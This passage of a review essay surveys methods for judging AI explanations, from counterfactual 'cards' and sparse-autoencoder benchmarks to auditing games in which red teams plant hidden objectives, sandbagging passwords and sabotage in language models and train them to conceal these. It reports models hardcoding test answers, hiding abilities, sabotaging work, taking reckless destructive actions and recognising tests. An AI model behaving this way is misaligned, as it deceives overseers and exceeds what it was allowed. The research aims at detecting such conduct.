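Günther and colleagues instead attach a card to each explanation that states what the reader may conclude from it. They start from what people tend to assume. The loan applicant who is told she needs $14,000 in her account will probably think that $15,000 is fine too, that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that similar applicants would get similar advice. All three assumptions can be false for a complicated model, and she has no way to know.

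The bank can check them. If f is the model's score, t is the score needed for approval and x_C is the profile that the counterfactual recommends, then the counterfactual is stable if there are lower limits l and upper limits u around x_C such that

f(x) ≥ t for every profile x with l < x < u

Inside these limits, the applicant will get the loan even if her details do not match the recommendation exactly. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with no such region, either around the recommended profile or around the applicant's own, gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. Knowing only that more savings never hurt is not enough. The region can also be too small to be useful in practice, so the card has to include its size.

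Their example uses a decision tree trained on historical German credit data. The card advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 DM. According to the card, this advice holds as long as her savings stay above that amount and she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of her dependants might. The condition about the checking account is odd enough that it might lead a bank employee to question the model, which a bare counterfactual would not have done.

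Cards can also warn people not to rely on the obvious reading of an explanation. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses SHAP with a model for heart disease. Age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a patient of 43 and about zero for patients of 53, so the doctor concludes that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. In one of their examples the opposite is true, because changing the patient's age also changes the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. The card varies the age of each patient in a group of similar patients, recomputes the prediction and draws a band around the results. The doctor can read the SHAP chart in the obvious way only if the band is narrow.

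This addresses the robustness problem in the visa case and makes the office responsible for stating the limits, so the applicant doesn't have to guess them. An auditor can also test the card's claims by picking profiles inside the stated region and checking whether the model approves them. But the office writes the card, so without an auditor the applicant has to trust it, and the card stops being valid if the office retrains the model. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings. The apartment-price experiments are a reason for caution, since extra accurate information distracted people in them.

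### Does the field need new foundations?

All of these proposals assume that good explanations of complex models exist and that the task is to select them. Afroogh and colleagues reject this assumption because they see a paradox at the centre of the field: an explanation detailed enough to be faithful is too complicated for most users, while one simple enough to understand misrepresents the model. If they are right, no scheme of weights or thresholds will find a method that is both faithful and intuitive enough.

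They would instead have experts in each field verify and certify what AI systems produce. They compare AI to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. They would keep the study of models' internals, but as technical research for specialists. They also cite an analysis of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that users' understanding improved most when they could interact with a system and adapt it, and that designers rarely offered this.

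This argument is strong when a deployer wants to know whether to rely on a model, because the medical evidence favours testing the model over showing people heat maps. But Afroogh and colleagues limit their critique to post-hoc explanations and take users' trust as the main goal. They mention recourse, the visa applicant's main concern, only as a further aim.

Certification can't do much for an individual applicant. A certificate might establish that the model is right about 95% of applicants, but she needs to know whether it is wrong about her and which entry in her file to correct. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a medicine works for most patients without explaining why a particular patient had a bad reaction.

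The paradox is also weaker against explanations that make a limited claim, as the lender's letter showed. Sokol and Vogt mention underground railway maps, which distort distances and directions but show correctly where to change trains. A passenger can understand and rely on such a map as long as she doesn't use it to estimate walking distances. The sentence about the visa applicant's savings is useful in the same limited way.

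## Language-model internals judged by the decisions they support

Unlike a visa applicant, developers and auditors can look inside a language model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. For years, researchers in this field mostly judged their methods by technical scores, much as the designers of saliency maps did. Since 2025, many of them have been asking whether the methods let anyone do something useful that simpler tools can't do as well.

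### What the research produces

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Suppose a bank uses such a model as a loan officer. From its activations, researchers might produce any of the following:

- a **probe**, which is a small classifier trained on the activations, for instance to detect whether an application mentions religion
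- a **feature**, which is a pattern in the activations that matches a recognisable concept, such as missed payments
- a **circuit**, which is the set of components and connections that carry out a task, such as comparing debt with income
- a **steering direction**, which is a list of numbers that someone adds to the activations to push the output one way, for instance towards caution

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so much of the work on features has used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every value is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from z. Each position in z is a candidate feature. The autoencoder learns without labels, and a language model usually writes a description of each feature afterwards. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*,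 give the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero values in z)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. These terms also gave researchers a convenient way to compare designs. In 2024, for example, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, presented a design that they said improved on the prevailing training methods. But nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so a good reconstruction can't confirm that the features are the right ones.

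### Sparse autoencoders as probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argued that if sparse autoencoders find meaningful concepts, they should improve performance on a practical task. They tested this with probing, on 113 datasets they collected of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. An ordinary probe can use all the activations, while the autoencoder probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers. They hoped that probes limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns when data were scarce or messy.

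To make the comparison fair, they simulated a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on held-out test data. They repeated the procedure with autoencoder probes as an extra option. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding the probes did not meaningfully improve performance with small or unbalanced training sets either.

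When the researchers changed the kind of text between training and testing, autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On French text it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

The choice of baseline strongly affected the results. Autoencoder probes that read only the last word of a text beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the autoencoder probes could use every word but the ordinary probes still read only the last, the autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that promising results had repeatedly fooled them in this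 way, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect users with harmful intentions and tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The autoencoder probes did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations. The linear probes performed well, and Smith and colleagues expect them to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute. The autoencoders did help the team find misleading patterns in its dataset, and removing those patterns probably helped the linear probes in the comparison.

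Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test was unfair. He thinks even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He would prefer tests in which people use their understanding of the features, for example by deleting the gender features from a model that guesses people's professions. This could work even without labelled examples that isolate gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also did well on that task.

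His objection weakens the probing results as evidence about whether the features are real. It matters less to someone choosing a tool to detect harmful requests, because the linear probe works better whatever the reason.

### Steering and detection in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether methods could control a model's output as well as read its activations. They took 500 concepts from descriptions of autoencoder features for two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For the steering test, a model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

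3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

so a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge gets nothing. For the detection test, the methods had to tell texts that contained a concept from texts that did not.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
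| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the sparse autoencoder on both tests.

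The linear probe was nearly the best detector and one of the worst at steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may do little to change what the model writes. A bank that can detect religion in its model's activations has therefore not yet found a way to stop religion from affecting decisions. Counting words scored 0.914 on detection, which suggests that this part of the test required little insight into the model.

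The autoencoder scored poorly on detection partly because its features were badly described. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen followed up on the labelling problem in May 2026. They matched features to the tags that people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches per forum after filtering. They tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. For several forums, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score, although prompting still did better.

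This result does correct the claim that autoencoder features can't steer. But Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different and often more complicated concepts. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. Their procedure also picks concepts for which the autoencoder already has a good feature, while a developer usually starts with a concept she needs to control. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it useful mainly in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is accurate.

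### Testing whether a mechanism is right

Steering scores don't test interpretability claims about how a model does something very well. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct tests, using four tasks: picking the right name to complete a sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

The first part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. To test a circuit, the researchers keep its components as they are and replace the activations everywhere else with those from a different input. They then measure how much of the model's behaviour survives:

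faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model favours one answer over another, C is the circuit, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit alone behaves like the full model. Mueller and colleagues total the distance from 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. On the name task with GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, random circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods 0.02 or 0.03. On the harder science questions with the larger Llama 3.1, random circuits scored 0.74 and the best method 0.18.

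The second part tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result. For example, someone who adds 17 and 25 by hand carries a one and gets 42. If the model does the same and researchers have found where it stores the carry, they can replace it with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, and the model should answer 32. On this task with Llama 3.1, a method that learned its features from the proposed algorithm succeeded in 54% of cases on average across layers, compared with 47% for selected neurons and 38% for autoencoder features. The gap between neurons and autoencoder features was smaller or absent in some other comparisons, but autoencoder features were no better than neurons overall.

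These tests measure faithfulness to the model's workings, not usefulness. For the second part, Mueller and colleagues also removed every example the model got wrong, although a developer debugging a model is usually most interested in its mistakes.

### Why good reconstruction may not help

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still be useless for a particular purpose. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is 10 for English text and −10 for French. The second is 1 if the user intends harm and 0 otherwise. An autoencoder with one feature for English and one for French captures over 99% of the variation in the activations, but it gives no information about harmful intent. A linear probe can use the second number to classify every case correctly.

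Training may even discourage a feature for harm. Adding one would reduce the squared error on a harmful request by at most 1, but it would add λ to the loss because one more value is non-zero. If λ is 2, the loss goes up. A larger autoencoder could avoid this penalty with a combined feature for "harmful request in English", but a probe that relied on this feature would miss harmful requests in French. Perhaps the feature for "living room" arose similarly.

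Experiments also suggest that the reconstruction score is a poor proxy. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, but the slight upward trend in probing performance was not statistically significant. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a different structure, but the result at least shows that a method can do well on its training objective and still miss most of the features researchers want it to find.

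### The pragmatic turn

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team named scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science as its two main goals. It stopped prioritizing this work after the probing experiments, partly because other groups had also reported failures in steering and in removing knowledge from models, and the few successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that if autoencoders were a big advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

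In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind team argued more broadly that researchers should choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure their progress on proxy tasks they can test today. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing something more complex only if these fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast.

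A pragmatic approach can still use model internals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws on work at Anthropic on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In that work, simple steering proved more effective than complex methods. Steering is more promising for this purpose than for adding the Golden Gate Bridge to an answer, which prompting can already do, because telling a model that it is not being tested might make the situation look like a test.

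### Actionable interpretability

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) turn this demand into a general standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. Simple baselines matter so much under this standard because the work on internals made no difference if a word count would have led the developer to the same decision.

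They place work on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely it specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how well experiments support the value of that action. Three studies show the range:

| Study | Concreteness | Validation | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues (2021) on how models store knowledge | Low | Low | They described certain layers as a memory in which patterns in the text retrieve stored content. This gave others a starting point but recommended no specific action. |
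| Kantamneni and colleagues on errors in a grammar dataset | High | Partial | An autoencoder feature pointed to ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labelled as correct, so the action is to relabel them. A vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of labels, but nobody tested whether relabelling leads to better models. |
| Meng and colleagues (2022) on editing facts | High | High | They built on the memory idea, specified which weights to change in order to alter a fact, and tested the edits. |

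Orgad and colleagues place the first and third studies at those ends of the scale. The grammar study shows why two dimensions are not quite enough. Its advice is concrete and probably right, but logistic regression found the same kind of errors, so someone could have corrected the dataset without looking at any features.

Orgad and colleagues distinguish five audiences: developers and researchers, engineers who deploy models, experts such as doctors, end users, and policymakers and auditors. They also sort actions by what those actions affect, and each kind of action needs a different test.

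| What the action affects | Example | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | A developer removes training examples that harm performance | Does it beat prompting or fine-tuning without damaging other abilities? |
| How people use the output | A doctor overrides a prediction that relies too much on a patient's demographic group | Do people make better or faster decisions, and is the explanation understandable and stable? |
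| Future practice | A regulator requires a safety audit, or researchers design a new kind of model | Does it make oversight more feasible or less costly? |

Their checklist for researchers has six points. The bank could apply it to the language models in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment, which let an applicant's religion affect some loan decisions without citing it:

1. **Define a clear goal.** The bank wants religion to have no effect on its decisions.
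2. **Identify the audience.** The developers can change the model.
3. **Propose a concrete action.** They should subtract a particular direction from the activations in a particular layer.
4. **Validate it empirically.** They rerun pairs of applications that differ only in religion and count how many decisions still change.
5. **Evaluate it in realistic settings.** They test the bank's own model on real files, since a small model and invented applications may behave differently.
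6. **Use actionable metrics.** They check that the change works better than an instruction to ignore religion, holds up in other settings and leaves unrelated decisions alone. They also check that the explanation is useful to its audience.

The last point is the hardest to satisfy, and most steering methods in AxBench would have failed it. It is also the easiest to get around, by choosing a weak baseline, as the whole-text probe experiments showed. Orgad and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they don't test whether researchers who follow the checklist have more impact. They do show that the problem persists even among people who care about it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

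### Research with no immediate use

Some researchers think this standard could hold the field back. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau's 2025 essay *In Defense of Curiosity*, which argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the same point, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

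The history of model editing supports this view. A reviewer who demanded an immediate application in 2021 might have rejected the memory idea that later editing methods built on. Newton and Darwin are weaker evidence because they are famous for work that succeeded, and the comparison leaves out curious people whose theories led nowhere.

Orgad and colleagues largely agree with Bau. They accept that exploratory work is necessary and do not ask every project to produce something useful straight away, but they claim the field will have more impact if researchers keep track of what their findings make possible. They add that applications help to test the findings, because an insight that lets someone change a model in a predicted way is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. Meng and colleagues' edits, for instance, were useful and also gave some support to the memory idea. Google DeepMind's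 team proposes a similar compromise, in which researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time and then check what they have learned on a proxy task.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critic of the team doubts that this compromise is stable, because researchers who must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals will end up keeping whatever improves the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. The worry is reasonable, since prompting won the steering test in AxBench but explains nothing about how the model works. But researchers can test understanding separately, so exploratory work can still face a demanding test. The carry experiment in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, for example, checks a claim about a model's mechanism whether or not the claim is useful.

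Simple methods may also become less adequate as models improve. A participant in the discussion with Marks suggests that people can answer many questions about today's models without looking inside them, but that this may not last. Looking inside should help most when a model's outputs reveal little about its objectives, as when researchers plant hidden objectives in models to test auditors.

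## Auditing language models with planted hidden objectives

Other people usually can't check a researcher's explanation of why a language model behaves as it does, because nobody knows the true answer. In an auditing game, one group of researchers, often called the red team, knows the answer because it trained the model to pursue an objective and to conceal it. Auditors who don't know the objective then investigate the model. An explanation tool counts as useful if auditors find the objective more often with it than without it.

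Suppose a red team trains the bank's loan-officer model to favour applicants who hold a policy with one particular insurer. An auditor studies the model's features and reports that it rewards financial prudence. Her answer can be marked wrong because the red team wrote down the planted objective before she started, which also prevents her from deciding afterwards that whatever she found was what she was looking for. For an ordinary model, the same explanation would be convincing, since a lender ought to reward prudence, and nobody could say what it left out.

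The game also tests the auditor as well as the tool, because the auditor has to notice the evidence, form a hypothesis and confirm it. Clinicians in the pneumonia trial often failed to act on evidence that was on the screen.

### Three winning teams out of four

Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games to validate alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden or unintended goals. Their 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, used a model whose objective was reward hacking, meaning it pursued high scores from the training process whether or not it did what the trainers wanted. The training material included documents describing this behaviour, and further training taught the model not to reveal its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

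The model learned to hide its objective when it answers as the assistant, so two techniques from this work have it write outside that role. The auditor can have it write the user's next message, or give it raw text to continue with no conversation. Neither technique requires access to the model's activations.

The result shows that auditors can sometimes find a concealed objective, which was not certain beforehand, but it does not establish how often they would. Even if we treat the teams as a random sample of auditors, three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to show which tool made the difference. If two teams with a tool had succeeded and two without it had failed, chance alone would produce that split one time in six. The game also used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it did not test whether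 the teams would have raised a false alarm about a model without one.

More rounds with the same people would not help, because they now know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can restart from the same state as often as needed. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won the game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If five agents each had an independent 13% chance of winning, at least one would win about half the time, but to pool their findings, someone would still have to recognise which agent was right.

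Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to these successes. One agent hypothesized from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. But Bricken and colleagues had developed their agent on this same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear constantly, while others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

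The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators had observed the behaviour. Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, and the document-trained ones did so about half the time. The researchers therefore added concealment training. A milder version trained the model on answers rewritten to remove the confession. A stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and it reduced confessions to about 1% or 2%.

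A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent acts as the auditor. In all 13 set-ups it can chat with the audited model and set that model's instructions, and in 12 of them it also gets one extra tool. At the end it lists ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every set-up 16 times on every model.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
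|---|---|
| Text completion, with help | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. "With help" means a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the agent, runs them and returns the results. Honesty steering is meant to make the model's answers more honest.

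Five of the set-ups used the model's internals. On document-trained models with the milder concealment, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment they made almost no difference, and with the stronger concealment they did worse than chat alone by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, which did badly as probes against simple baselines, also provided little benefit here. Their one clear success was on a document-trained model sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in one run of 16 by chatting and in eight with the autoencoder, because it used features about AI governance to choose its questions. But it found the same behaviour in 15 runs using text completion with help.

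These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that interpretability was key, but differences between the two studies could explain this. Bricken and colleagues' agent could also search the training data, and it faced a different kind of target. It audited only one model, and the researchers knew that model's peculiarities when they designed the agent. A tool can be decisive for one model without helping on average across 56.

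### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three likely reasons:

- **The agent doesn't use the tool enough.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway.
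- **The tool distracts it.** Under honesty steering, models often admit to misconduct that they don't engage in, and the agent wastes its time on false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that only had chat.
- **It can't turn the evidence into a hypothesis.** One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

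The last failure resembles the doctor's problem with a heat map, which she also has to interpret herself. It means that a tool's score in isolation is another proxy measure. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that how a tool is packaged for the agent may matter less as agents become more capable. If so, the ranking of the tools could change.

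The scoring is lenient about wrong guesses. An agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right, and every model in the benchmark has something to find. In practice, people would soon stop taking an auditor seriously if she reported ten suspicions about every model.

### Innocent models in the line-up

The UK AI Security Institute ran an auditing game that penalized false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team made five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not hide their abilities, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

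In the first phase, a team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply deception probes to the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. The probes worked better than methods that used only the models' outputs, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the models' odd habits also triggered the probes, and the auditors couldn't tell which positive results to trust.

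In the second phase the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so the team still got only two out of five right, which is worse than guessing. The auditors could reliably remove the hidden behaviour but not reliably tell which models had it. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, but it isn't enough for an auditor who has to report whether a model is deceiving its testers.

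Anthropic had better results with an easier target. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the company's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that were not. A human auditor correctly classified all five within two hours, using about 2,100 conversations that an automated agent had staged with each model. He did not examine the models' activations.

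On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, including explicit statements of intent to sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit would catch a model that makes no effort to hide.

### Internals as evidence about a released model

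Developers have begun to cite analyses of models' internals in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes experiments with several interpretability methods as part of the alignment assessment. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, has a section on such methods, including large-scale monitoring of activations during training.

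The June card for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate this admission. But an outsider with access only to the model's outputs could not check it, even by provoking similar actions and reading what the model wrote, because the claim is about the model's activations.

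Anthropic's own research gives reason for caution. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary transcripts, such as a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. They edited the prompt, for instance by renaming the parameters, and sampled 30 new responses to measure whether the behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.8 agents had to predict the outcome. Some agents only read the transcript, while others could also examine the activations with a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words.

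None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could normally see both in the transcript already. The output almost never indicated whether one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence. They also say that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so nobody can tell how much the tools added.

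A claim about awareness is not obviously causal, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that detecting such a state can be valuable in itself. But they note that these claims often imply a causal claim. For example, if Mythos 5 knew its actions were wrong, stating the rules more clearly would probably not have stopped it, and Anthropic would need a different remedy. Anyone who can run the model could test that implication by adding the rule to the prompt and counting the reckless actions.

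Examining a model's internals matters most when its behaviour is an unreliable guide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses its alignment assessment to argue that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two newest models generated text suggesting that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic said that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict. As behavioural tests become less reliable, developers will want to rely more on activations, even if the tools for reading them have not improved.

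### What an outside auditor would need

Auditors distinguish several kinds of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as sending a model inputs and seeing its outputs, and white-box access as full access to the activations, weights and architecture, with grey-box access in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers source code, training data and the developer's own test results. Outsiders currently have very limited access beyond black-box, and only at the developer's discretion.

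Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats such access as only the minimum, but notes that it works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and shows how the system actually behaves, whereas activations can be misread.

The auditing games support parts of both positions. The best tools in AuditBench did not use the model's activations, so a regulator who insisted on getting the weights might be asking for the wrong thing. But those tools need more than an ordinary chat window, because the auditor has to write the start of the model's answer or remove the conversation format. The most effective method in the sandbagging game required permission to train the model. A developer could allow all of this without handing over the weights by running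 the auditor's experiments on its own computers.

Checking the claim about Mythos 5 would take more. An auditor would need:

1. the transcripts of the reckless actions, including any that Anthropic examined and did not report
2. the activations, and the tool that Anthropic used to interpret them
3. the ability to edit the prompt or the activations and run the model again
4. a second group of readers who see only the transcripts, to show what the tool adds

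*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests considering the highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, when a decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. It treats time as a separate part of access, which is sensible because the sandbagging auditors lost despite having 240 person-hours, and an outside tester may get less.

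Until outsiders have such access, readers of a system card can only check whether its conclusions follow from its own evidence. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this check and finds that some conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods warrant, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe. In Bovens's terms, the developer gives an account but also decides how much of it others can question.

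### Are planted objectives easier to find?

All of this evidence comes from deliberately planted objectives, which may be easier to find than objectives that arise by accident in training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. The results from Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest that planted objectives are easier to find, since text completion with help succeeded on more than 80% of runs with document-trained models. These models had been trained on thousands of descriptions of their own hidden behaviour, and a model that picked up a bad objective by accident would have no such documents to repeat.

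Karvonen and colleagues' result strengthens the objection. They chose their three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but the tools added nothing on behaviours that nobody had planted. The comparison is imperfect, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden objective. Still, the tools did worse than their results in the games alone would have suggested.

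Researchers also rarely check whether a model with a planted objective still resembles an ordinary one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists five things to measure, including whether the model has kept its general abilities and whether its activations still look natural. According to the paper, Marks and colleagues reported only how often the model shows the target behaviour, which is one of the five.

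Taylor and colleagues argue that planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Their red team trained the models specifically to fool auditors. Because this training was direct, the models did not need to reason about sandbagging in writing, where an auditor might have read it. A model that developed the strategy itself might reveal it, although it might also adapt to the investigation.

The other reply is to make the planted models more realistic. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a trade-off between how reliably a model shows the behaviour and how plausibly the behaviour could have arisen in real training. It aims for realism, whereas most earlier work favoured reliability. AuditBench takes the easier approach of varying the training method. This exposes tools that work only on models trained in one way, though it doesn't make any single model more natural.

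If planted objectives are easier to find, a tool's failures in these games are more informative than its successes. That would make the weak results of the white-box tools on AuditBench's hardest models more worrying. It would also mean that a laboratory that wins a game has shown only that its audit can catch an easy case. Laboratories should still play these games, including when they plan to cite activations as evidence about a released model. Before making such a claim, a laboratory could run the same analysis blind on one model with a planted objective and one without, and publish both results alongside the claim.

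## Written reasoning as an explanation: chain of thought in tests and investigations

Anyone can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes on the way to an answer, whereas auditors need special tools to read its activations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras's theorem to work this out as 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Users first got such text by telling chatbots to think step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce it by rewarding good final answers.

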